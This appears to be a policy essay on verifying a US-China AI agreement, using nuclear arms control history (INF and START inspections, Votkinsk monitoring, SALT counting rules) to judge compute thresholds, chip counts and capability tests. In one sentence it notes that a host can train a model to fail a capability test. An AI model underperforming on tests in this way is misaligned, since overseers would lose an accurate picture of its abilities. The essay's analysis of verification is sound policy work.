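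| AI clusters | The building is visible, but its work is not | Widely in the economy, and increasingly in armed forces | Nothing yet |

Vaynman and Volpe tested the idea on 24 military technologies since the 16th century. They counted 29 cases, because some technologies changed position over time, and judged that 23 strongly support the theory. That result is less impressive than it sounds, since they scored the cases themselves and some were easy tests. For example, no government signed a treaty limiting motor vehicles, but it isn't clear that any wanted one.

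Chemical and biological technology are the hardest pair for Vaynman and Volpe's framework to explain. Both have low distinguishability, little military integration and a great deal of civilian integration, yet Vaynman and Volpe put modern biology in the dead zone and chemistry outside it. Chemistry got an inspectorate with broad industry support, while biology got none, so something besides distinguishability and integration must have mattered. Quantity may have, because a militarily useful stock of nerve agent takes tonnes of ingredients that inspectors can trace, and politics may have too. Vaynman and Volpe accept that other factors matter and don't claim that technology decides the outcome.

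### Is AI in the dead zone?

Vaynman and Volpe expected in 2023 that controls on military AI would face "insurmountable challenges", because the difference between a military system and a civilian one might lie deep in its code, and inspecting that code could reveal much about a country's other weapons and products. Their data set leaves out components such as microprocessors, so it contains no direct precedent for a treaty that counts chips. Daley places AI clusters between missile silos and fermenters. A cluster is a large industrial installation that needs power, cooling and scarce chips, but it may handle commercial and classified work side by side.

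The example agreement avoids part of the difficulty because it covers every training run above 10²⁶ operations, whatever its purpose, so inspectors don't have to decide whether a model is military. They do have to tell a large training run from a month of serving customers, which is hard, but depends on how the chips were used rather than what somebody intended. A similar rule requiring the declaration of every fermenter above a certain size would not be enough for biological weapons, because a small fermenter can produce a dangerous quantity of anthrax. Small AI systems may become similarly dangerous as developers learn to do more with less compute.

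Even when a technology is easy to recognize, inspecting it may expose classified work if it is widely used. In such cases, governments have tended to rely on their own intelligence or confine inspectors to certain places. Under the Korean armistice of 1953, for instance, inspectors could count incoming weapons only at designated ports. An AI agreement could similarly confine its inspectors to chip factories and borders, though the Korean inspections broke down within three years.

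Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments could instead restrict behavior, whose effects others can see. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war without limiting their production. Two governments could likewise agree not to use AI to attack each other's power grids. But they would learn of a violation only after the damage was done, and might still argue about who caused it.

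### Do weapons precedents fit AI at all?

Baker argues in detail that nuclear precedents do apply to AI verification, at least for training on large numbers of specialized chips. For each main obstacle to verification, he asks whether a successful nuclear system overcame one at least as bad. States would dislike revealing where their data centers are, but nearly all have disclosed their nuclear energy facilities, and Washington and Moscow even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. By his rough calculations, inspecting data centers would cost no more than nuclear safeguards do. Governments also lack the legal powers and habits that AI inspections would need, but the strongest nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones. IAEA inspectors, for example, covered only research reactors at first.

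The argument depends on preparations that nobody has completed. Engineers would have to develop secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing the data on them, and governments would have to build a modest system they could expand quickly. Baker also compares the obstacles one at a time, whereas an AI agreement would face all of them at once. He wrote before the bombing of Iran's declared nuclear facilities made disclosing a site look more dangerous.

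Whether an AI agreement can be verified depends on which part of AI it covers. Harack and colleagues expect rules on data centers to become verifiable within years, but they see little prospect of the same for rules on AI-enabled weapons. An army can change the software in a drone soon after an inspector leaves, and a drone's computer is small enough to fit almost anywhere.

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz argue against an "IAEA for AI". They write that nuclear technology has few uses, while AI has uses almost everywhere. They describe the nuclear system as an export cartel whose members control materials that others can't easily get. They see no equivalent for AI, since smugglers move chips, China may learn to make its own, and anyone can copy a finished model. They would rather build on bodies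 that set common standards, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

This is a strong objection to any plan for keeping advanced AI away from most countries. It is weaker against the example agreement, which doesn't deny technology to anyone. If China makes its own chips, the agreement still requires it to declare the large sites that use them. Copying a model doesn't defeat the rule on training runs either, because the original run still has to happen somewhere. But copying makes it much less useful to discover that run late.

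Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* also looks outside the nuclear field for precedents, to past efforts to control information technologies. It treats artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that could match people at most intellectual work, as another such technology. These precedents help less with verification, because governments have rarely agreed to inspect one another's information technology.

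Another difference is that private companies build the leading AI models, while the first nuclear weapons came from government programs. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, warn that these companies can change global security faster than governments can write rules. Ankit Panda and Christopher LaRoche criticized the nuclear comparison in a *Foreign Affairs* essay that year. According to the notes to their podcast episode, *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026), they see governing AI at home as the harder and more urgent task, and one that should come before international frameworks. The 2001 protocol partly supports this view, since the American government could not promise access to drug companies that did not want inspectors. But domestic rules and trial inspections would also help prepare for a treaty, so this advice is compatible with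 Baker's.

The hardest objection is that each side may hope to gain a lasting advantage from AI. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, write that the United States, China and other states are investing so heavily in AI because it could greatly increase a state's power. Daley thinks an exchange of warnings makes sense only while neither government expects a small lead to last. If a government that is ahead believes a few more months will give it a permanent advantage, it has no reason to tell its rival what it is training.

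Kahn and Horowitz doubt that AI works this way. They argue that a country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, whereas AI becomes more useful by degrees, though they allow that a future superintelligence might change that. If they are right, one of the main arguments against an agreement like the example is weaker, because a government that is slightly ahead gives up little by declaring its training runs. But if Dodge and Hochberg are right about the stakes, each side has more to gain by cheating than the Soviet Union had in 1972, and neither could safely sign another treaty without inspectors.

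## What did American and Soviet inspectors check on site?

The United States and the Soviet Union began inspecting each other's missile sites in July 1988. Each side gave the other a list of how many missiles it had and where they were, reported any changes, and let the other's inspectors check the list against the missiles. The inspectors saw only a sample at a time, but the host didn't know which base they would choose, so it had to keep the whole list accurate.

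### Counting missiles before destroying them

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The treaty text, in the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, required both sides to list every such missile, launcher and base, and to update the list every six months. Until it was destroyed, a missile had to be at a listed site or in transit between two of them. The owner had to complete each transit within 25 days and report it within 48 hours of its end. A satellite photograph of a banned missile anywhere else would show a violation.

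| Inspection | What the inspectors did | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Compared missiles and equipment with the first lists | 114 American and 31 Soviet inspections |
| Elimination | Watched crews destroy the missiles | 2,692 missiles |
| Closeout | Confirmed that a site had stopped all work on banned missiles | Sites leaving the system |
| Short-notice | Returned to current or former sites | 60 by each side in three years |
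| Factory gate | Checked what left one plant in each country | Up to 13 years |

For a baseline inspection, a team of up to ten flew to an agreed airport. Between four and 48 hours after landing, the team named the site it wanted to see. The host then had nine hours to get the team there. The inspectors had 24 hours on site and could look inside any building, vehicle or container large enough to hold a banned item. They couldn't use their own cameras, so an escort took any photograph they asked for and gave each side a print.

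According to the American inspection agency's official history, the baseline inspections took 60 days. American teams covered 129 sites in the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and the two sides together recorded 7,681 missiles and other listed items. Separate teams weighed and measured one example of each type to give later inspectors reference measurements.

Crews then cut up, blew up or launched the missiles while inspectors watched. Each country could first remove the nuclear devices and guidance systems, so inspectors verified the destruction of missiles but not of warheads. The Soviet Union destroyed the last of its 654 SS-20s, the missiles that had most worried Western Europe, in May 1991.

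### A permitted missile that resembled a banned one

The Soviet Union had assembled the SS-20 at a plant in Votkinsk and was still assembling the SS-25 there. The SS-25 was an intercontinental missile, which the treaty allowed. The first stages of the two missiles looked alike, and so did their canisters and the railcars that carried them. Inside the canister, the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three. The second stage of the SS-25 was also 20 cm longer than that of the SS-20.

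American negotiators feared that the Soviet Union might send new SS-20s out of the factory in SS-25 canisters, or hide old ones that way at military bases. Inspectors used imaging to check for new SS-20s leaving the factory and neutron detectors to check for old ones at the bases. Later accounts often conflate the two methods. For example, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) calls the missiles "externally identical" and mentions only the neutron detectors.

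*INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* (Federation of American Scientists), the official history's chapter on the factories, describes how up to 30 American inspectors lived beside the Votkinsk plant and watched its exits day and night, but could not go inside. They weighed and measured departing vehicles and let the small ones go. If a railcar held a missile, they could scan it with CargoScan, an X-ray system that showed the length and diameter of the missile's stages. They could also have a canister opened eight times a year.

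The eight openings would have been a weak check on their own. If the plant had shipped 80 missiles in a year and five had been disguised SS-20s (both figures are invented), eight random openings would have had about a 42 percent chance of finding at least one. Scanning every missile was the stronger safeguard, and the openings were a backup in case a trick fooled the scanner.

The scanner also caused the worst dispute at the plant. In March 1990, the Soviet side had still not accepted its operating procedures, and three missiles left the plant unscanned. The inspectors used one of their openings on the first and checked the other two by hand. Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, and experts from both governments spent five days at Votkinsk working out changes. The scanner was running by the end of the month, according to the Federation of American Scientists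 copy of the history.

Neutron detectors would have been no use at the factory, because missiles left it without warheads. Inspectors used them at former SS-20 bases that the Soviet Union had converted for the SS-25. An SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 only one, so their canisters gave off different patterns of neutrons. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* explains the procedure:

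1. In the summer of 1989, an American team took reference measurements at one SS-20 base and one SS-25 base.
2. At a converted base, inspectors measured each canister from the outside, while their hosts watched and recorded the same data.
3. If a reading was within 50 percent of the reference, both sides accepted the missile as an SS-25. If not, the host had to open the canister.
4. Whatever the readings, the inspectors could pick one canister at random and have it opened.

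Three similar warheads give off roughly three times as many neutrons as one, so inspectors could easily tell three from one even with a tolerance of 50 percent. The tolerance also spared them from taking a precise measurement, which might have revealed something about the warhead's design.

The two governments were supposed to agree on how to use inspection equipment within 30 days of the treaty's entry into force in June 1988. They didn't sign the rules for neutron measurements until December 1989. If an AI agreement took effect while the parties were still negotiating over inspection equipment, it could lose a similar amount of time, and developers might release several generations of models in the meantime.

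### One inspection of a deployed missile

START I, signed in 1991, extended inspections to long-range missiles. It had 12 types of inspection, including one that checked whether a missile carried more warheads than the treaty attributed to it. New START, in force from 2011 to 2026, reduced these to two. It also required both sides to declare the actual number of warheads on each deployed missile.

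American inspectors who wanted to check a Russian missile gave at least 32 hours' notice of their arrival, without naming a base. Under normal rules they named the base within four hours of landing, according to a State Department analysis on the website of the International Panel on Fissile Materials. The host then had to restrict movements there. The team leader chose a missile only after the briefing on site.

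Russian crews could cover a missile's reentry vehicles, the cones that protect warheads on their way back through the atmosphere. Each cone holds one warhead, and the covers had to leave the number of cones visible, as the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* (2026) explains. The inspectors counted the covered cones without seeing any warheads and compared the total with the declaration for that missile.

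The inspectors also read the missile's unique identifier. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Annex on Inspection Activities* shows that each side marked its own missiles and bombers, using its own technology, and could never change a number. A host could in principle have put the same number on two missiles, but inspectors could have caught this by finding both, or by finding one at a base when the records placed it elsewhere.

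The order of these steps made cheating difficult. A host that had put extra warheads on some of its missiles learned which base would be inspected only after the inspectors had landed, and which missile only once they were at the base. If 50 of a side's 500 missiles carried extra warheads, one random check would have a 10 percent chance of finding one, ten checks a 65 percent chance, and 30 checks a 96 percent chance.

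Under New START, each side could make 18 inspections a year. Ten were Type One inspections, at bases with deployed missiles, submarines or bombers. The other eight were Type Two inspections, at places such as storage sites that held only non-deployed weapons. START I had allowed 28 short-notice inspections a year, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* notes that each New START inspection covered more.

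The Arms Control Association reported that the two sides had carried out 252 inspections and exchanged more than 14,700 notifications by February 2018. The inspections filled both sides' quotas for seven years, and the notifications averaged about six a day. The inspections checked samples of the notifications and the six-monthly database, which the U.S. State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012) describes together as a "living document".

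Under New START, Russia gave 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fueled missile left the Votkinsk factory, so that the United States could watch for it by satellite. The treaty provided for no resident inspectors there.

### Why the inspections worked

Inspectors were looking for large missiles in a small number of places. Because they cared only about objects above a certain size, the host could keep filing cabinets, small rooms and most vehicles closed without arousing suspicion. The INF Treaty was also easier to verify because it eventually allowed none of the missiles it covered, so even one would have been a violation.

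Both sides were subject to the same kinds of inspection, though the Soviet Union had far more sites to open in 1988. The United States made no permitted missile that resembled a banned one, so the reason for watching Votkinsk didn't apply to any American factory. It still accepted up to 30 Soviet inspectors at the gate of a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II.

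The two governments also began with weapons they were giving up. Baker points out that they tried inspections on intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones, where the stakes were higher. Negotiators for START I followed events at Votkinsk closely. New START's declared warhead count for each missile came more than 20 years after the first INF inspections.

It is hard to say how much of the success was due to the methods, because the first inspections took place while the Cold War was ending and the leaders on both sides wanted them to succeed. With less goodwill, the dispute over the scanner might have lasted much longer than a month.

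### A baseline for data centers

The example agreement could copy this sequence. The United States and China would exchange lists of every site with more than 10,000 high-end AI chips, with a diagram of each site and the identifiers of its chips. Each government could use the fingerprints described earlier to disclose its entries one at a time, as inspections came due. The host would stop servers from leaving the site during a visit, but the chips could keep running.

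Nobody has a complete count of such sites. The estimate cited earlier, of 335 to 1,325 large data centers worldwide, includes many that have nothing to do with AI and probably misses others. The chip count of 20.2 million allows at most 2,020 sites with 10,000 chips each, and the real number must be well below that because the largest sites hold far more.

Suppose a baseline visit takes ten inspectors three days, with one day to compare the building with its diagram and two to test about 300 chips. The INF Treaty let each side run ten baseline inspections at once, and the table uses the same limit. The table also assumes that each country has half the sites, and it leaves out travel.

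| Sites in both countries | Inspector-days | Time to finish |
|---|---|---|
| 400 (the number assumed earlier for the tiered system) | 12,000 | 60 days |
| 1,325 (as if every large data center in the high estimate were an AI site in one of the two countries) | About 40,000 | About 200 days |
| 2,020 (the ceiling) | About 61,000 | About 300 days |

The figure in the first row is lower than the 14,302 days that IAEA inspectors spent in the field in 2023. If most of the sites were in the United States, Chinese inspectors would need more time than American inspectors, just as American inspectors had more to do in 1988.

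Later visits would take less work. New START's quota would be too small, because 36 visits a year would reach each of 400 sites only about once every 11 years. Making 100 visits a year, each as thorough as the first, would take 3,000 inspector-days, or 25 people each spending 120 days a year on site. That amount of work is manageable, though finding enough qualified inspectors might be difficult.

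Some visits should follow the Type Two model and go to warehouses and repair depots. The Super Micro prosecution, which involved warehouses full of dummy servers, shows why inspectors can't visit only the buildings where chips are running.

### Notices of moves and new clusters

Chips move and break far more often than missiles do. If a country declares 10 million chips and 5 percent fail each year, its companies replace 500,000 a year, or about 1,400 a day. A separate diplomatic message for each would be absurd. Companies could instead update a shared register automatically and save formal notices for large changes:

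- **Large shipments:** the owner reports any movement of more than 1,000 chips within 48 hours of arrival, with a list of identifiers.
- **New sites:** the owner gives 30 days' notice before a site passes 10,000 chips. This would cost the builder little, because connecting that much power takes months anyway.
- **Linked sites:** the owner reports a new high-speed connection between sites that would let them train a model together.

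Missile treaties didn't need a rule like the last one, because connecting two missile bases doesn't produce a bigger missile.

### Watching the factory gate

Gate monitoring would be most useful at plants that make AI chips or assemble servers, because inspectors could record chips before anyone could hide them. At Votkinsk, inspectors could ignore any vehicle too small to hold the longest stage of an SS-20. Inspectors at a chip factory would have to consider even employees' bags, because a chip fits in a coat pocket.

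Chip inspectors would do better to work inside the factory. Manufacturers test each chip before shipping it, and an inspector at the test station could record its identifier and whether it passed. The American inspectors at Votkinsk never had such access, and chipmakers would worry about exposing their production methods. A camera and a sealed scanner at the end of the line might be enough, since inspectors only need to know how many chips come out.

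Servers are easier to watch than chips because they are heavy and travel in crates. A factory that ships a million chips a year in eight-chip servers sends out about 340 servers a day, so most of the scanning would have to be automatic. Inspectors could open random crates, much as they opened canisters at Votkinsk, to check that the chips inside matched the scan. Gate monitoring at server plants would still miss chips that left the chip factory unrecorded.

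New START's lighter method, notice before a missile leaves the factory, wouldn't work on its own for AI servers. A satellite can follow a missile on a railcar, but it can't tell a crate of servers from a crate of other goods.

### Company property and other countries

Arms control has dealt with private ownership before. The plant at Magna belonged to Hercules, a private company, but Hercules was making missile parts for the US government, which could offer it more work or take work away. The owner of a large data center may have thousands of customers in dozens of countries, and contracts that promise to keep outsiders away from their data. The American government would need a law giving inspectors access, and probably money to compensate companies for interruptions.

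Many of the chips are also in countries that would not have signed the agreement. The INF Treaty faced a similar problem because both sides had based missiles in allied countries. According to *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, inspections there required the host countries' consent. West Germany, Britain, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands agreed to admit Soviet inspectors, while East Germany and Czechoslovakia admitted American ones.

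Washington and Moscow owned the missiles they kept in other countries and could have withdrawn them. A data center in Southeast Asia might belong to a local company that rents its chips to a Chinese developer, and neither Beijing nor Washington could order that company to admit inspectors. The two governments could require their own companies to use only foreign sites that accept inspections. That would cover known customers, but not a developer that rents through a shell company.

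Chip factories would be harder to inspect. Almost all advanced chips come from Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory, so Taipei is unlikely to welcome resident Chinese inspectors. Both governments might accept a neutral inspectorate, but Beijing would object to any arrangement that treated Taiwan as a state.

Even with access to every building, visiting inspectors would mainly be checking the site rule. New START limited the number of deployed warheads, so inspectors tested the limit directly by counting the cones on a missile. Counting chips wouldn't test the rule on training runs. At the converted Soviet bases, inspectors could measure a physical difference between what the treaty allowed and what it banned. There may be no such difference between a declared training run and an undeclared one, because the same chips can run the same program in both.

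## What can a treaty count when the thing that matters cannot be seen?

New START inspectors could count the warheads on a missile because both governments had by then spent two decades admitting each other to their bases. Earlier negotiators, who had no such access, also cared about warheads, but a warhead fits in a small truck, so they limited larger objects that satellites could photograph. Those objects were proxies, countable things that a treaty limits in place of the thing that matters. Most proposals for AI agreements use compute as a proxy for what a model can do, and nuclear history shows how such a proxy can fail.

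### Silos instead of warheads

The SALT I agreement of 1972 limited launchers, meaning the underground silos and submarine tubes that fire long-range missiles. For five years, the United States could have no more than 1,054 silos and 710 tubes, and the Soviet Union no more than 1,618 silos and 950 tubes. Digging a silo takes many months and leaves a large hole, and both countries built their submarines in known shipyards. Either side could hide a spare missile in a warehouse but couldn't fire it at short notice without a launcher.

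The agreement did not limit how many warheads each missile carried. Engineers had recently learned to put several on one missile and aim each at a different target. By 1978 the United States had three warheads on each of 550 Minuteman III missiles and about ten on each of 496 Poseidon submarine missiles, for a total of roughly 6,600 warheads on 1,046 launchers. The Soviet Union replaced its heaviest missiles, most of which carried one warhead, with the SS-18. By the mid-1980s it had 308 SS-18s in silos, each with ten warheads.

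SALT I was not the only cause of the growth in warheads. The United States had begun installing multiple warheads on its missiles in 1970, partly to overwhelm Soviet missile defenses. But once the agreement limited launchers and not warheads, adding warheads was the obvious way to strengthen a force. Both governments could comply while adding thousands of weapons to their arsenals.

### Counting by type

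SALT II, signed in 1979, dealt with this through counting rules, which set how many limited items an observable object counts as. If either side had ever flight-tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every missile of that type counted as having them. A test flight covers thousands of kilometers, and radar can detect the missile releasing its warheads, so neither side had to look inside a silo. The rule was designed to overcount. In two missile fields in Ukraine, some of the 180 silos held old single-warhead missiles but looked like silos for the six-warhead SS-19, and the Soviet Union agreed to count all 180 as multiple-warhead launchers.

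Aircraft needed a different rule because the same airframe might be used as a bomber, a tanker or a submarine hunter. SALT II required "functionally related observable differences", visible features that show whether an aircraft can operate as a bomber, such as bomb bay doors. The US Air Force later added curved fairings to the wing roots of B-52Gs that carried cruise missiles, so that Soviet satellites could identify them. The US Senate never approved SALT II, but both governments largely observed it until 1986.

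START I (1991) assigned each missile type a fixed number of warheads. Each Minuteman III counted as three and each Trident II as eight, regardless of how many it carried. This removed the reward for packing more warheads onto a missile, but it also gave countries little reason to load fewer. The treaty had a separate procedure for lowering a type's assigned number, within limits.

New START (2010) counted the actual warheads on each missile, which inspectors could confirm on site. This method didn't work for bombers because neither country keeps nuclear weapons loaded on them in peacetime, so the count would usually have been zero. The negotiators agreed to count each bomber as one warhead.

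Suppose a country has 300 Minuteman IIIs with one warhead each, 200 Trident IIs with four each, and 50 B-52Hs that can carry 20 cruise missiles each. It has not used START I's procedure for lowering the number of warheads attributed to each type of missile.

| Weapons | Count under START I | Count under New START | Warheads it could launch as loaded, with full bombers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 Minuteman III | 900 | 300 | 300 |
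| 200 Trident II | 1,600 | 800 | 800 |
| 50 B-52H | 500 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Total | 3,000 | 1,150 | 2,100 |

The same force counts as 3,000 warheads under one treaty and 1,150 under the other, and neither total matches the number it could launch. Under New START, the country could remove 50 warheads from its missiles and add 50 bombers. Its total would stay the same, but it could launch 950 more warheads.

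Neither side did much of this, because bombers are expensive and New START also limited the total number of missiles and bombers. The negotiators had favored bombers on purpose, because a bomber takes hours to reach its target and is less useful for a surprise attack than a missile that arrives in 30 minutes. A counting rule can push an arsenal in a safer direction if the negotiators think about what it will encourage.

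### Four tests for a proxy

Judging by this history, a good proxy is visible to the other side, hard to hide, closely tied to what matters, and hard to exploit. Silos were easy to see and hard to hide, but they were closely tied to what mattered only until engineers changed the number of warheads per missile. The possibility of making that change also made silos easy to exploit as a proxy.

Some of the same qualities appear in California's frontier AI law. When the state reviews which developers the law covers, it must consider whether a developer can tell before training that it will be covered, and whether outsiders can verify this, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*.

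| Proxy | Visible? | Costly to hide? | Tied to capability? | Hard to exploit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations in a training run | No, except through records or instruments | Not at a known site without instruments | Fairly closely, but less each year | No. Developers can split runs or move work outside training |
| Number of chips | Yes, once inspectors are inside | Yes, for large sites | Loosely | No. Owners can install better chips |
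| Total chip performance | Mostly, from the chip model and a speed test | Yes, for large sites | Better than the number of chips | Partly. Designers can improve whatever the formula omits |
| Electric power | Yes, roughly | Yes at 100 megawatts, less so at 10 | Very loosely | No. Newer chips do more with each watt |

American export controls have produced a small version of the SALT I problem. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of chips that combined high computing speed with very fast links between chips. Nvidia responded with the A800, which kept the computing speed of its restricted A100 but cut the link speed by a third. A year later, the United States dropped the link test and tightened the limits on computing performance. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had about a seventh of the H100's peak computing speed but faster memory. Running a finished model depends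 heavily on memory speed, so the H20 was much more useful than one would expect from its official computing score.

An agreement that counts only operations per second would have the same weakness on a larger scale. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while its raw computing capacity had grown 2.6 times. The number of operations a chip can perform is therefore a poor guide to how many AI agents it can run.

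### How the tie to capability is loosening

The size of a training run was once a reasonable guide to how its model would compare with others. Developers have since found ways to get more capability from the same number of operations, as missile engineers did from the same number of silos.

The largest source of change is algorithmic efficiency, meaning better training methods and data. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. They assumed that

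capability = *k* × ln(training operations) + *b*

where *k* measures how much a model gains from extra compute and *b* measures the quality of its training methods. To estimate *k*, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods, and got an average of 0.168. Among the leading models, *b* rose by about 0.297 a year. A year of better methods was therefore worth as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six.

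The estimate is rough. It depends on three families of four models each, and the plausible range runs from no gain to fiftyfold a year. When Ho and colleagues looked at the models with the best methods instead of the highest scores, the central estimate was ninefold. The gains may also be smaller for small runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a technique that saves about 10 percent in a small run but makes a very large one four times as efficient. If so, a hidden site with few chips would benefit less than the sixfold average suggests.

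Training on another model's outputs, known as distillation, adds to the problem. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained six smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its large R1 model. It reported that one with 32 billion weights beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several tests of mathematics and coding. The smaller models gained abilities that had taken much more compute to develop. Ho and colleagues' estimate doesn't include these savings because they left out distilled models.

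Developers can also add capability after training. A reasoning model works through intermediate steps before it answers, and it usually does better on hard problems when it takes more of them. Daley points out that this extra computation can produce new abilities without a new training run. In Ho and colleagues' data, every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, but their training also changed, so the extra steps explain only part of the improvement.

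The clearest evidence comes from Anthropic, which used under 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed this that December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Public estimates had typically been too high, so outsiders weren't measuring this proxy well even for a famous company. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum post, one reader called the news bad for agreements that rely on compute and noted that the figures include the later stages of training. Another replied that the largest models may have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" models.

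Under the example agreement, then, Anthropic wouldn't have had to declare most of its 2026 training runs, but it would have had to declare the large data centers where it ran them.

### The life of a fixed threshold

Suppose that reaching some level of capability takes 10²⁶ operations today. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, it will take 10²⁶ ÷ 6 ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations after one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two. A run one-tenth the size of that threshold will be enough after ln 10 ÷ ln 6 ≈ 1.3 years, or about 15 months.

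| Efficiency gain per year | Operations needed after two years | Time until a tenth of the threshold is enough |
|---|---|---|
| None (low end of the range) | 10²⁶ | Never |
| Sixfold (central estimate) | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 15 months |
| Ninefold (models with the best methods) | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 13 months |
| Fiftyfold (high end of the range) | 4 × 10²² | 7 months |

A site with 1,000 H100s would need nearly eight years to do the run today. Two years from now, at the central rate, it could match the result in about 80 days. The owner would never have to declare the site or the run.

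Whether this ruins the threshold depends on its purpose. If the two governments want to know about every model that could help design a biological weapon, a fixed threshold becomes useless once training runs below it can produce such a model. If they want to know who is about to take the lead, it works as long as the leading developers' runs stay above it. Kaplan's figures suggest that even for this second purpose, the threshold already needs to be lower than 10²⁶.

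### Why compute is still worth counting

Efficiency gains also help the companies with the most chips. A developer that gets six times as much from each operation can use the saved compute for a stronger model. At the central rate, a rival with a tenth of the chips would need about 15 months to reach the leader's present level through better methods alone, assuming it learned the leader's methods. Compute therefore gives some indication of who can reach a new capability first, but not of how many others will follow.

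The leading companies behave as if compute matters. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023 (You, 2026, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). Kaplan still describes compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

These figures also help show which compute to count. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁶ operations on H100s costs about $140 million, or 1.4 percent of what Anthropic spent in that quarter. Most of the rest must go on work such as experiments, generating data and serving customers. A count of chips at large sites includes the compute used for that work, nearly all of which a threshold for individual training runs would miss.

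Daley makes a more modest case for using compute. A large training run needs chips, power and coordination, and it can leave evidence before the model is finished. Compute is therefore a usable warning sign in the near term, though it doesn't measure capability and won't remain a good proxy forever.

### Thresholds that fall

The simplest fix is to lower the threshold as methods improve. Domestic laws already include ways to change their thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can amend that figure without a new law. California is more cautious, and its Department of Technology only sends recommendations to the legislature. Lawmakers there also removed the attorney general's power to adjust a definition by regulation, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

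Two rival governments would find every revision harder to agree on, so a treaty might schedule the threshold's decline in advance. They would have to choose a rate despite huge uncertainty. If they chose sixfold a year and the true rate was fourfold, the threshold after two years would be less than half as high as it needed to be, and companies would file many unnecessary declarations. If the true rate was ninefold, the threshold would be more than twice as high as it should be.

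A lower threshold is also harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten examine how far the threshold can fall before each enforcement method stops working. They expect the search for hidden sites to fail first, since satellites may become unreliable below about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. Today it takes about 32,000 H100s to finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. If the threshold fell sixfold a year, a run at the threshold would need fewer than 10,000 after eight months and fewer than 900 after two years. Monitoring known chips and tracking new ones from the factory work better at low thresholds because inspectors follow each chip individually, though they would still have to deal with more sites and owners.

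### Testing the model instead

Capability tests address what the governments care about, and interest in them is growing. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends mandatory independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. In a treaty between rivals, testers would still face the problems described earlier. A model's failure on a test proves little, and a host can train its model to fail. Inspectors also can't test a model they don't know exists.

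One alternative is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first and usually largest stage of training. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's figures, but noted that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems and write code. A developer bound by a limit on loss could move its effort to that stage, much as the superpowers moved theirs from launchers to warheads. An inspector could measure loss only with access to the model and an agreed set of text.

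Tests might be more useful for setting the compute threshold than for judging each model. The two governments could adapt SALT II's type rule so that once anyone has shown that a run of a certain size can produce a dangerous capability, every run of that size or larger counts as able to produce it. Inspectors would not have to prove what a particular model could do, and a host could not escape the rule by making its own model fail a test. Like the type rule, this one would overcount. But while the Soviet Union couldn't hide a missile's test flight, a developer that found a much more efficient method could keep it secret and produce the capability with a run below the threshold.

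Public test scores could help show when a revision is due. When Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in the pace of progress, their scale usually detected it within two or three months. But when they simulated steady progress, it gave a false alarm 38 percent of the time on average. This is accurate enough to justify calling a meeting of technical experts, but not changing a treaty automatically.

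### Limiting all the chips

A third remedy is to limit the combined performance of all the AI chips each country holds. That total stays the same whether the chips' owner trains one model or ten, splits a training run between sites, or uses the computing power to generate longer answers. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include caps on chip production, which would have a similar effect over time.

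A cap on chips doesn't stop better methods from getting more out of each chip. If raw computing capacity keeps growing by a factor of 2.6 a year and efficiency by a factor of six, effective capacity grows by a factor of about 16. Freezing the number and quality of chips would reduce that to six, and might reduce it further because researchers need chips to discover better methods. The treaty's formula for chip performance would have to include memory and link speeds, or designers would focus on improving whatever it left out.

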